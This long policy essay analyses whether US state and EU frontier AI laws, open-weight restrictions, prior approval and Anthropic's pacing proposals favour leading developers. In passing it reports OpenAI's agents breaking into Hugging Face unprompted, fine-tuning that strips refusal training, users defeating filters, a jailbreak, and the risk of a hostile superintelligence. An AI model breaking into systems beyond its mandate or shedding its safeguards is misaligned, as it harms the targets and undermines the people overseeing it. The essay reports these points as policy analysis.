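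Researchers will have the same trouble finding a comparison group for the AI laws. Any developer whose models are available to users in California, New York or Illinois has to comply, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That includes practically every major developer in the world. There are also far fewer frontier developers than apps, so even a large effect might be impossible to distinguish from chance. Comparing developers just above and just below $500 million would avoid some of these problems, but only a few developers may be that close to the threshold.

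### Could the exemptions shrink?

The laws can cover more companies over time even if they aren't amended. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models above that threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* recommends raising such thresholds over time so that they still cover only a few systems. If legislators don't, more small developers will have to file the basic reports, though the revenue threshold would still exempt them from the other duties.

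Officials can also change the rules deliberately, and this is easier in New York than in California. California's legislators would have to amend SB 53 after receiving recommendations, whereas New York's regulators can write some rules directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final law gives this power to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Direct rulemaking makes it easier both to correct a threshold that covers too many companies and to add duties with little public attention.

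When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also called for stronger rules. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. It also worried that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. A critic could reasonably see this as the first step in the strategy that Sacks described, though more detailed reports from large developers would cost Anthropic money too and would not affect an exempt start-up.

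So far, legislators have added duties for large companies, such as the Illinois audit, but have kept or raised the revenue threshold that protects small ones. This fits the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Newsom consulted after his veto, that regulation should be proportionate to the risk and that companies should have the resources to comply.

The revenue threshold matters most for smaller developers. If a state required the $2 million audit from companies with revenue of $100 million, the audit would cost them 2% of revenue. If the state required it from every frontier developer, some would pay 20% of revenue, as in the earlier example, and the fixed-cost argument would be much more convincing.

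### Which companies lobby for regulation

Large companies sometimes support rules that raise their own costs. In 2009, Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Smaller cigarette companies opposed the law, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models why a market leader might do this and tests the model on American companies' lobbying reports.

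In their model, a regulation raises a large company's costs but also drives out some weaker competitors, whose customers then buy from the companies that remain. Suppose a rule costs every company in a market $2 million a year, and ten small companies that each earn $1 million close as a result. If the market leader gains $5 million in profit from their former customers, it is $3 million better off. Large companies therefore support rules that mainly add fixed costs, but companies of every size oppose a rule that only adds a cost to each item sold.

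To test this, Macedoni and Weinberger classified about 3,000 lobbying reports by hand and trained a machine-learning system to classify the rest. A search for words such as "support" would not have worked, because a company might support a resolution to repeal a rule. The system was right 86–87% of the time. A later version of their paper, *Lobbying for Regulations* (2026), uses more than 20,000 reports.

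Macedoni and Weinberger found that a company at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter regulation than one at the 25th. The difference was greater in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs were mostly fixed. Large companies might also support rules to shape them, to advertise their quality or to improve their reputation. In their summary for ProMarket, Macedoni and Weinberger report that the link between size and support remained just as strong after they accounted for measures of each motive.

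These results make Sacks's suspicion reasonable, but the theory fits SB 53 badly. In the model, the regulation applies to every company in the market, and the leader gains because small companies close. If the ten small companies in the example are exempt, they stay open, and the leader pays $2 million and gains nothing. SB 53 burdens Anthropic's large competitors rather than small companies. Anthropic may have hoped to make OpenAI or Meta spend more on safety, but that would be a different strategy from keeping start-ups out.

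Support for regulation is also too common to prove much on its own. According to Klement's *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, about two thirds of the lobbying reports with a clear position supported regulation. A 12-point difference between large and small companies is a tendency across thousands of reports, and doesn't explain why a particular company supported a particular bill.

### How large developers' positions changed

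Most leading developers did not welcome state regulation from the start, which suggests that it did not obviously protect them. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the more demanding bill that Newsom later vetoed, and argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Google and Meta also objected to the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

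| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed it | Asked for changes, then gave it qualified support |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Said after it passed that it could "live with it" | Endorsed it before it passed |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Praised it | Supported it |

The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53. The blog AnIntent quotes an OpenAI spokesperson praising Illinois legislators' "thoughtful framework" and says Anthropic claims to have been the first lab to back the Illinois bill.

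The early opposition is evidence against the idea that the leading developers planned these laws together to protect themselves. It is weaker evidence about any one developer, because SB 1047 would have created new liability for harms and SB 53 didn't. A company could consistently oppose SB 1047 as too expensive and accept SB 53 because it could afford to comply more easily than its rivals.

OpenAI may have changed its position because it decided that state laws were coming anyway and preferred similar ones in each state, or because it was already doing most of what they required. AnIntent points out that OpenAI had also supported another Illinois bill, which would have shielded developers from liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. Backing both bills suggests that OpenAI was more concerned about lawsuits than audits. That motive is self-interested, but it would not necessarily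 hurt smaller developers, who might want the same protection from liability.

We can't tell from these positions how the laws affect competition. OpenAI could have supported the Illinois audit for selfish reasons without gaining anything from it. Anthropic's support for SB 53 could have been sincere even if the law made it harder for a company nearing the $500 million threshold to compete. If a large developer lobbied to lower that threshold, that would reveal more about its motives, but Anthropic didn't ask for this in its list of improvements to SB 53.

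## Do these rules work against open-weight models?

The American frontier AI laws now in force put little extra pressure on open-weight models. They require developers to publish plans, summarise their tests and report incidents, which a company can do whether or not it publishes its model's weights. Rules that required developers to withdraw a model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards would be much harder on open-weight developers, because a company can't do any of these things once the weights are public. A revenue exemption helps a company that can't afford to comply, but even a rich company can't control copies on other people's computers.

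### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

The developer of a closed model can screen requests with a second program, keep records and quickly replace the model. An open-weight developer can do these things only for people who use the copy it runs. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening program. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which often undoes its training to refuse dangerous requests.

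| Duty | Can an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes |
| Test the model before release | Yes, though the tests should include modified versions |
| Hire an independent auditor | Yes |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes, until it publishes them |
| Report incidents | Only those it hears about |
| Correct a fault after release | Partly, because the old copies remain |
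| Monitor users and block misuse | Only on its own service |
| Shut down every copy | No |

A duty that both kinds of developer can meet may still affect them differently. Suppose two companies train identical models that each give useful answers to 40 out of 100 test questions about biological weapons. The closed developer adds a filter that lets only one answer through. The open-weight developer can supply the same filter, but users can remove it, so a realistic test would still count 40. If the law allowed only models that scored 5 or less, only the closed developer could release its model.

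That may be fair. The closed model is safer if the filter works, just as a bank with safer borrowers needs less capital. But if users find a way around the filter within a month, the closed model's score was too optimistic, and the law has rewarded its developer for a bad estimate.

### The shutdown duty in SB 1047

Critics often cited California's vetoed SB 1047 as a bill that open-weight developers couldn't obey. Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely. The early text extended this requirement to copies and modified versions, and could be read as covering those on other people's computers. On that reading, nobody could have legally published the weights of a model large enough to fall under the bill.

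Legislators fixed this before they passed the bill. They limited the duty to training runs, models and modified versions that the developer itself controlled.

The final bill was still harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones. It prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a modified version would cause or enable mass casualties or similar harm. A closed developer could reduce that risk by monitoring its customers, but an open-weight developer had to predict, before release, what strangers might do to the model.

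SB 53 has neither the shutdown duty nor the ban on risky releases. The framework it requires from developers must cover the security of unreleased weights, so publishing the weights doesn't break the law. The deadline for reporting a critical incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, and open-weight developers will probably discover fewer incidents. That makes their reporting duty lighter, but it also means the state learns the least about their models, which are the hardest to control.

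A shutdown duty could return, because Newsom's executive order of September 2026 asked for recommendations on a government-verified "kill switch". If the switch had to work on every copy, the rule would in effect ban open-weight frontier models. If it had to work only on copies the developer runs, open-weight developers could comply, but the switch wouldn't affect downloaded copies.

### Where the European exemptions end

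Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

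Not every downloadable model qualifies. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't open enough if it prohibits commercial use or restricts companies with many users. Meta's Llama licences, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

The exemption also ends when a model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, as the developer of a closed model must. The EU's code of practice sensibly requires developers to protect the weights only until they publish them, and its security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can already download.

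Other provisions are harder for open-weight developers to comply with. Under the code, safeguards should withstand attempts to defeat them, including by fine-tuning, and should suit the way the developer distributes the model. The Act lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer could take the weights off its own website but couldn't recall copies that others had already downloaded.

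Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the code anyway. It evidently thought it could comply, though the Commission has yet to show how strictly it will apply these provisions to an open model.

### Which open-weight developers the laws cover

OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published open-weight models. They owe the full American duties because of their revenue and their largest models, which are mostly closed. None of the three states requires a release report for an open model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

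The leading Chinese developers are harder to classify, because outsiders often have to guess how much computing power they used. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and by the number of tokens in its training data. GLM-5.5, an unreleased model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Models of this size usually use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. If GLM-5.5 used 5% of them and trained on 50 trillion tokens, it would need about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than four times the European threshold but less than half the American one. At 10%, it would fall just short of the American threshold.

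If these companies cross the threshold, their duties will depend on revenue. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, has revenue far above $500 million. Z.ai and Moonshot, which publishes the Kimi models, would owe only the basic reports unless their revenue also exceeded $500 million.

The American laws also apply to foreign developers, but a state attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no American office or assets. American developers might therefore bear costs that their Chinese competitors avoid. That would put some of the leading companies at a disadvantage, whereas the usual accusation is that the rules favor them.

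How much this matters depends on how close open models are to closed ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that copying from American models could bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. His estimate is for Chinese models rather than open ones, but the two groups overlap heavily. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released that month, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. These tests cover only part of what the models can do, so they don't show that Kimi K3 had caught up overall.

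If open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, safeguards that apply only to closed models don't protect the public for long. But restricting open models would also increase closed developers' sales more than it would if the gap were larger, because customers now have a serious alternative.

Open models already have many American users. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a congressional report on why American companies have come to depend on Chinese open-weight models, and cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August, 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to the congressional report, this figure could understate their use, because companies can run open models on their own computers. The figure could also overstate their use, because many customers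 buy access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that existing laws are keeping open models out.

### The letters of July 2026

Kimi K3's release led to reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model and of using restricted Nvidia chips.

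The Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 start-ups and small technology companies, wrote to the administration on the same day. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) reports that the association said losing access to these models would stifle competition, entrench established companies and act as a tax on intelligence. The association cited a survey of founders connected to the start-up investor Y Combinator, in which almost half of the responding companies ran most of their operations on open-weight models. Nobody has independently checked the survey, and companies that depend on open models may have been more likely to answer it.

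The association accepted tougher requirements for foreign-controlled models in government systems and critical infrastructure. It wanted American developers to have the right to publish weights unless the government could show that publication itself created a material risk and that narrower safeguards wouldn't be enough.

Two days later, a group of larger companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. They argued that open models let customers avoid depending on one supplier and save expensive frontier models for the tasks that need them. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but said closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see. They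 urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

Anthropic didn't sign. David Sacks, who had made the earlier accusation of regulatory capture, said the company was lobbying to hamper Chinese competitors, as Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. Amodei replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals or foreign armies, but would protect American AI companies from competition.

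He asked for three other things: tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted a ban, but each of his three proposals could also hamper its competitors. Anthropic also gave up little by opposing a ban if the administration wasn't planning one. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* cites anonymous sources who told Politico that senior officials hadn't seriously considered an outright ban.

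In August, the White House adopted a voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release and left published open models unrestricted, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By November, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but they had not banned or otherwise restricted the models or punished their developers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

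### Who would gain from restrictions

Suhail Doshi, a founder in the Little Tech Association, said a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and be "great for Anthropic". American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, so a start-up that spends $10,000 a month on a Chinese model could pay up to $300,000 a month if it had to switch. That is the extreme case, because many start-ups could switch to a cheaper American model or, if the ban allowed it, keep running weights they had already downloaded.

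Anthropic has a lot to gain from weaker competition. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company was charging premium prices, had reached a $965 billion valuation in May, and was preparing to go public. AI Central's *Cui Bono* points out that chip controls and action against distillation would both protect Anthropic's investment in training.

The signatories of the open letter had commercial reasons too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft rents them computing power. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, described itself in 2025 as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. SpaceX bought Anysphere, which built one of its coding models on a version of Kimi.

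OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the company as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, but within days it had signed the letter defending them. OpenAI publishes an open model but makes most of its money from closed ones, so restrictions could help or hurt it, depending on their details.

These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they aren't evidence of which claims are true. Nvidia would want to sell chips and Anthropic would want less competition whether or not open models were dangerous.

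### Distillation and chips

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer benefits from work that another company paid for. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

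If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, the answers would total 400 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 50 trillion in the earlier example. At $10 per million tokens, they would cost $4 million, compared with $140 million for a training run at the American threshold. So distillation could be a cheap way to improve a model, but it couldn't replace most of the training.

This fits what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects that action against distillation will mainly slow post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model, and that limits on computing power will affect the large training runs that come first.

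Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes in the model's design. The number of exchanges can't settle this, because it measures how many answers people collected, not how much those answers improved a particular model.

The two sides partly agree on distillation. The signatories of the open letter defended it as a common and legitimate technique, but accepted that "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" should address unlawful copying from closed models. Amodei said he agreed with that. The difficulty is deciding what counts as unlawful and who has to prove it.

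Independent open-weight developers would have little to fear if the government penalised only companies it could show had broken another developer's terms. But if every developer had to prove that its model wasn't distilled, a small one might have to document the origin of trillions of tokens. Open-model advocates worry about this kind of indirect restriction. Either rule would mainly protect closed developers, because open-weight developers often permit distillation and can't tell when someone distils a downloaded copy.

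Chip controls may have a larger effect. In November, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for some overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which had been due in November, could be delayed until 2027, partly because of safeguards against distillation.

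These reports rely on anonymous sources, and the rule's full effect isn't yet clear. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get permission. Even so, the reports are better evidence of harm to the leading developers' competitors than anything that has emerged about the state laws. The controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether it publishes weights, so an American open-weight developer could benefit from them as much as Anthropic does.

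### Should open and closed models face the same tests?

The safety argument for testing open models before release is strong because a developer can't take back published weights, whereas a closed developer that misses a dangerous ability can add a safeguard later.

How much this matters depends on the danger. Amodei's main example is biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He disputes the open letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wants tests to settle such questions.

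The answer is less clear for cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with a commercial model, but its safeguards blocked them. They instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. In this case an open model helped a defender, but the developer of a closed model could have solved the same problem by giving trusted investigators fewer restrictions.

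Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes between risks that justify acting before any harm appears and those that don't. A hostile superintelligent AI might give no warning, so waiting would be foolish. Criminal hacking is harmful but familiar, and governments can respond once they see it getting worse. This distinction is useful, but waiting is riskier with open weights because the model used in an attack will still be available even if governments restrict the next one.

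Testing would not necessarily hurt small developers, because Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. But most members of the Little Tech Association are worried as customers. If a powerful open model failed a test and its developer couldn't publish it, start-ups would lose a cheap supplier even if they never had to take one themselves.

The consequences of failing the test would matter more than its cost. If developers only had to publish the results, both closed and open-weight developers could comply. If failure blocked the release, a closed developer could add a filter and try again, while an open-weight developer would have to make the model itself safer. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which might make this easier. Until such methods work reliably, a strict test could leave only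 closed developers able to release the most capable models.

Regulators could limit the damage to competition by asking how much risk a new model adds. If people can already download a model that is equally good at helping with biological weapons, blocking a second one does little for safety and protects closed developers from a competitor. The EU's code applies similar reasoning to security. This approach wouldn't help the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability, but the safety argument for blocking that release is also the strongest.

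To be effective, equal testing would also have to be global, as Amodei accepts. He hopes China would cooperate on biological weapons because it faces the same danger. Without an agreement, an American company that failed a test would have to keep its weights private, while a Chinese company could publish an equally dangerous model. The rule would then hurt American open-weight developers most, and Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to compete with the Chinese model.

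## Would prior approval or an agreed slowdown protect the leading developers?

Prior approval could protect the leading developers more than a duty to publish does, because a regulator can keep a newcomer's model off the market. An agreed slowdown could also protect them by letting rivals stop racing to improve their products. Whether Dario Amodei's proposals would protect them depends mostly on who has to wait. If only the most advanced models are delayed, companies with less advanced models get a chance to catch up.

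### Why approval is a higher barrier than publication

Requiring approval before release would be a barrier to newcomers even if the regulator charged no fee, because waiting is harder for them. Suppose an established company and a newcomer finish similar models, each spends $50 million a month on staff and computers, and the regulator takes three months. The delay costs each of them $150 million. The established company can cover this by selling its previous model, but the newcomer has nothing to sell yet. A requirement to publish a safety framework doesn't impose the same wait, since a developer can write one and release its model the same day.

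The regulator can also refuse approval. Officials get the blame if they approve a dangerous model, but few people notice when a safe one is never released, so officials have reason to be cautious about unfamiliar companies and methods.

These worries date back to the first proposals for prior approval. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), co-written by employees of leading developers, discussed licensing as one option and named centralisation and regulatory capture among the risks. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposed requiring approval before a large training run and again before release. Salvador recognised that approval can favour established firms. To limit this, his scheme would cover only the largest projects, and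 he wanted regulators to screen out safe models early and minimise paperwork.

Amodei proposed a form of approval in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted outside experts to test the most capable models and a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

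That same month, the government used a power of this kind against Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed approval before making its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models available to any foreign user. Anthropic took both models offline the same evening. It complained that the government was reacting to a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a way around the models' safeguards) and that the same standard, applied to all developers, would stop nearly all new releases. A leading developer evidently can't count on friendly treatment from whoever grants approval. But an order aimed at one company also helps its competitors, so a regulator with wide discretion could distort competition for or against the leading developers.

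Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, objects to approval before release for a different reason. She told Axios that companies are so eager to launch quickly that the checks could easily be rushed (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). She would prefer regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter. That would probably be easier on newcomers too, since they wouldn't have to wait for a separate review before each launch.

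### What Amodei's two essays propose

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
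2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out the economic difference between that step, which binds only the company that makes the promise, and the other two, which also bind its competitors.

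On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* turned this into an outline for federal legislation with five principles. The table combines the essay's own list with details from a summary by Hot Air, a conservative website that opposes the plan:

| Principle | What companies would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model before training or internal use, as well as before release | – |
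| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by agencies or organisations they license | The government, at the training stage or later |
| Embedded evaluators | Give evaluators employee-like access | – |
| Speed limit | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | An agency could lengthen the wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Meet safety and security requirements tied to a model's capabilities | A qualified agency, such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

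None of this would give leading developers the relief that banks get from an internal-model permission. Amodei rejected the safe harbour that California's legislators had considered for certified developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". Amodei also thought states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws. The leaders could gain from his plan only if it held back their rivals.

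### Which companies would have to comply

Amodei says the regulation he supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". A critic quoted by Hot Air disputes this, saying that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what today's most advanced models use. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher.

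If 10²⁶ operations cost $140 million, as estimated earlier, 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million. Many well-funded start-ups can afford that, so a law whose only test was 10²⁵ operations would cover far more companies than SB 53 does.

But the framework that Anthropic published in June included a financial test. The Decoder reports that a developer above 10²⁵ operations would be covered only if it also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that had spent $14 million on training would have been exempt. The critic's charge is mostly wrong unless the sample legislation left out this test, in which case it is serious. The spending test also covers low-revenue laboratories that California's threshold exempts. These are among the most likely challengers to Anthropic and OpenAI, though they should be able to afford to comply, given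 what they spend on research.

### The case that a slowdown is a cartel

David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, attacked Amodei's approval plans in August 2026, before either pacing essay appeared. He said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

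Other critics criticized the essays themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he also asked who would restrain the officials holding the off switch. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026) compared the plan with the trade associations of the 1930s, through which American companies, with the government's help, coordinated to keep prices up.

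The magazine's economic argument is better than its historical one. AI companies spend heavily to avoid falling behind each other. Suppose two rivals each spend $10 billion a year on training, and neither pulls ahead. If both cut back to $6 billion, each saves $4 billion and keeps its customers, who get slower improvements for the same price. The two companies would be acting as a cartel, but they would raise profits by restricting how fast they innovate rather than how much they sell.

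Such a deal is fragile without legal backing, because a third company could spend $10 billion and overtake them both. A legal limit prevents this by binding the third company too. Amodei's plan is hard to judge because a sincere safety agreement needs the same protection. If one company refuses to slow down while the others make their models safer, it takes their customers and the public gets the unsafe model anyway.

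In the September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". Critics can read this as an admission that the leaders would keep their positions, and defenders as an explanation of why they might agree to slow down at all.

### Can a company slow down alone?

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that in September Anthropic had promised to let others watch it but not to slow down alone. By the second essay it had gone a little further, postponing pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. For 14 days, it also stopped using new frontier-advancing models in research on later models, except for safety work.

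Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That supports his claim that a company can't slow down much alone. Anthropic imposed 14 days on itself but wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. This difference also supports his claim, though a company that wanted to hold back its rivals would be expected to propose the same thing.

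Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they are right. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving models' capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. A company trying to catch up on a late model would be unlikely to move staff this way. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei accepted that it would make up for some of the delay.

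### Could slower companies catch up?

A cartel protects its members' positions. A limit that binds only at the frontier would do the opposite. Suppose a leading company finishes a new model on 1 January, and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April. The proposed speed limit could work in two ways:

| Rule | Leader can use its model in research from | Rival can use its model in research from | Leader's head start |
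|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 January | 1 April | 3 months |
| Three-month wait for models that advance the frontier | 1 April | 1 April | None |
| Three-month wait for every new frontier model | 1 April | 1 July | 3 months |

The leader loses its head start in using AI to build AI if "more capable" means more capable than anybody's existing model, but keeps it if the term means more capable than the company's own previous model. Anthropic's internal rule covers models that advance the frontier, which is closer to the first definition, the one that helps rivals. Under either definition, the leader could still sell its new model during the wait unless another rule prevented it.

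The rule that ties safety requirements to capabilities would work similarly at first. The leader reaches a threshold, has to stop until its safeguards are good enough, and loses time while others approach. If the leader has published its methods, the others can copy them when they reach the same threshold and may get through faster than it did. If it has kept them secret, it could move on while the others are stuck, and the threshold would protect its lead. A company that supports such thresholds because it expects to pass them first has a selfish reason to take safety seriously.

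It is also unclear which leaders would be protected. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), thinks others will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on one index of coding agents. Hot Air cites another index on which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An American law might give Google time to overtake Anthropic but would do little to slow Moonshot. Anthropic could still benefit if the government combined the law with tighter chip controls, which Amodei also wants.

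### What antitrust law allows

Well before these essays, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) examined how competing developers could pause together if one of them found a dangerous ability in a model. The legal obstacle to such a pause is the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

According to *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, including bare agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to develop better models more slowly could be illegal per se. An article on the legal site Lawfare warns that the details that make a pause credible, such as what triggers and ends it, also make it look like an agreement about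 when rivals will bring products to market.

Even the rule of reason might not help much, because it weighs effects on competition, not safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Judges might decide differently if the danger were a pandemic or runaway AI, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on that.

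Companies have safer options. Each can invite evaluators in without making an agreement with its rivals. They can also do joint safety research while each sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures protection that Holland & Knight calls only partial.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. The American Conservative quotes him asking for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller 2026) describes a request to let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The scope of a waiver matters a lot because agreeing on pace would require rivals to reveal when they expect to have new products, whereas they can compare tests for biological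 weapons without discussing their business plans. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

Legislation would avoid most of this legal problem. If Congress sets the limits, companies don't have to agree on them with each other, and antitrust law generally lets companies lobby for rules that hurt their competitors. A statute can still restrict competition as effectively as a private agreement. But legislators would at least have to set the limits in public, and could change them if the leaders' profits grew while safety didn't improve.

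### Who chooses the evaluators?

Evaluators could favour Anthropic by going easy on its models or being harsh on its rivals'. In his September essay, Amodei named METR as a possible evaluator. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack. The American Conservative objects that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

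METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The magazine could still be right about the foundation's support, because a foundation isn't an AI company. But the magazine gives no amount or date for that support, so its article doesn't establish that METR depends on the money or that Karnofsky influenced the decision to give it. The article also cites no finding that METR softened for Anthropic. The family connection is still a good reason not to let Anthropic pick its own evaluator under a mandatory scheme.

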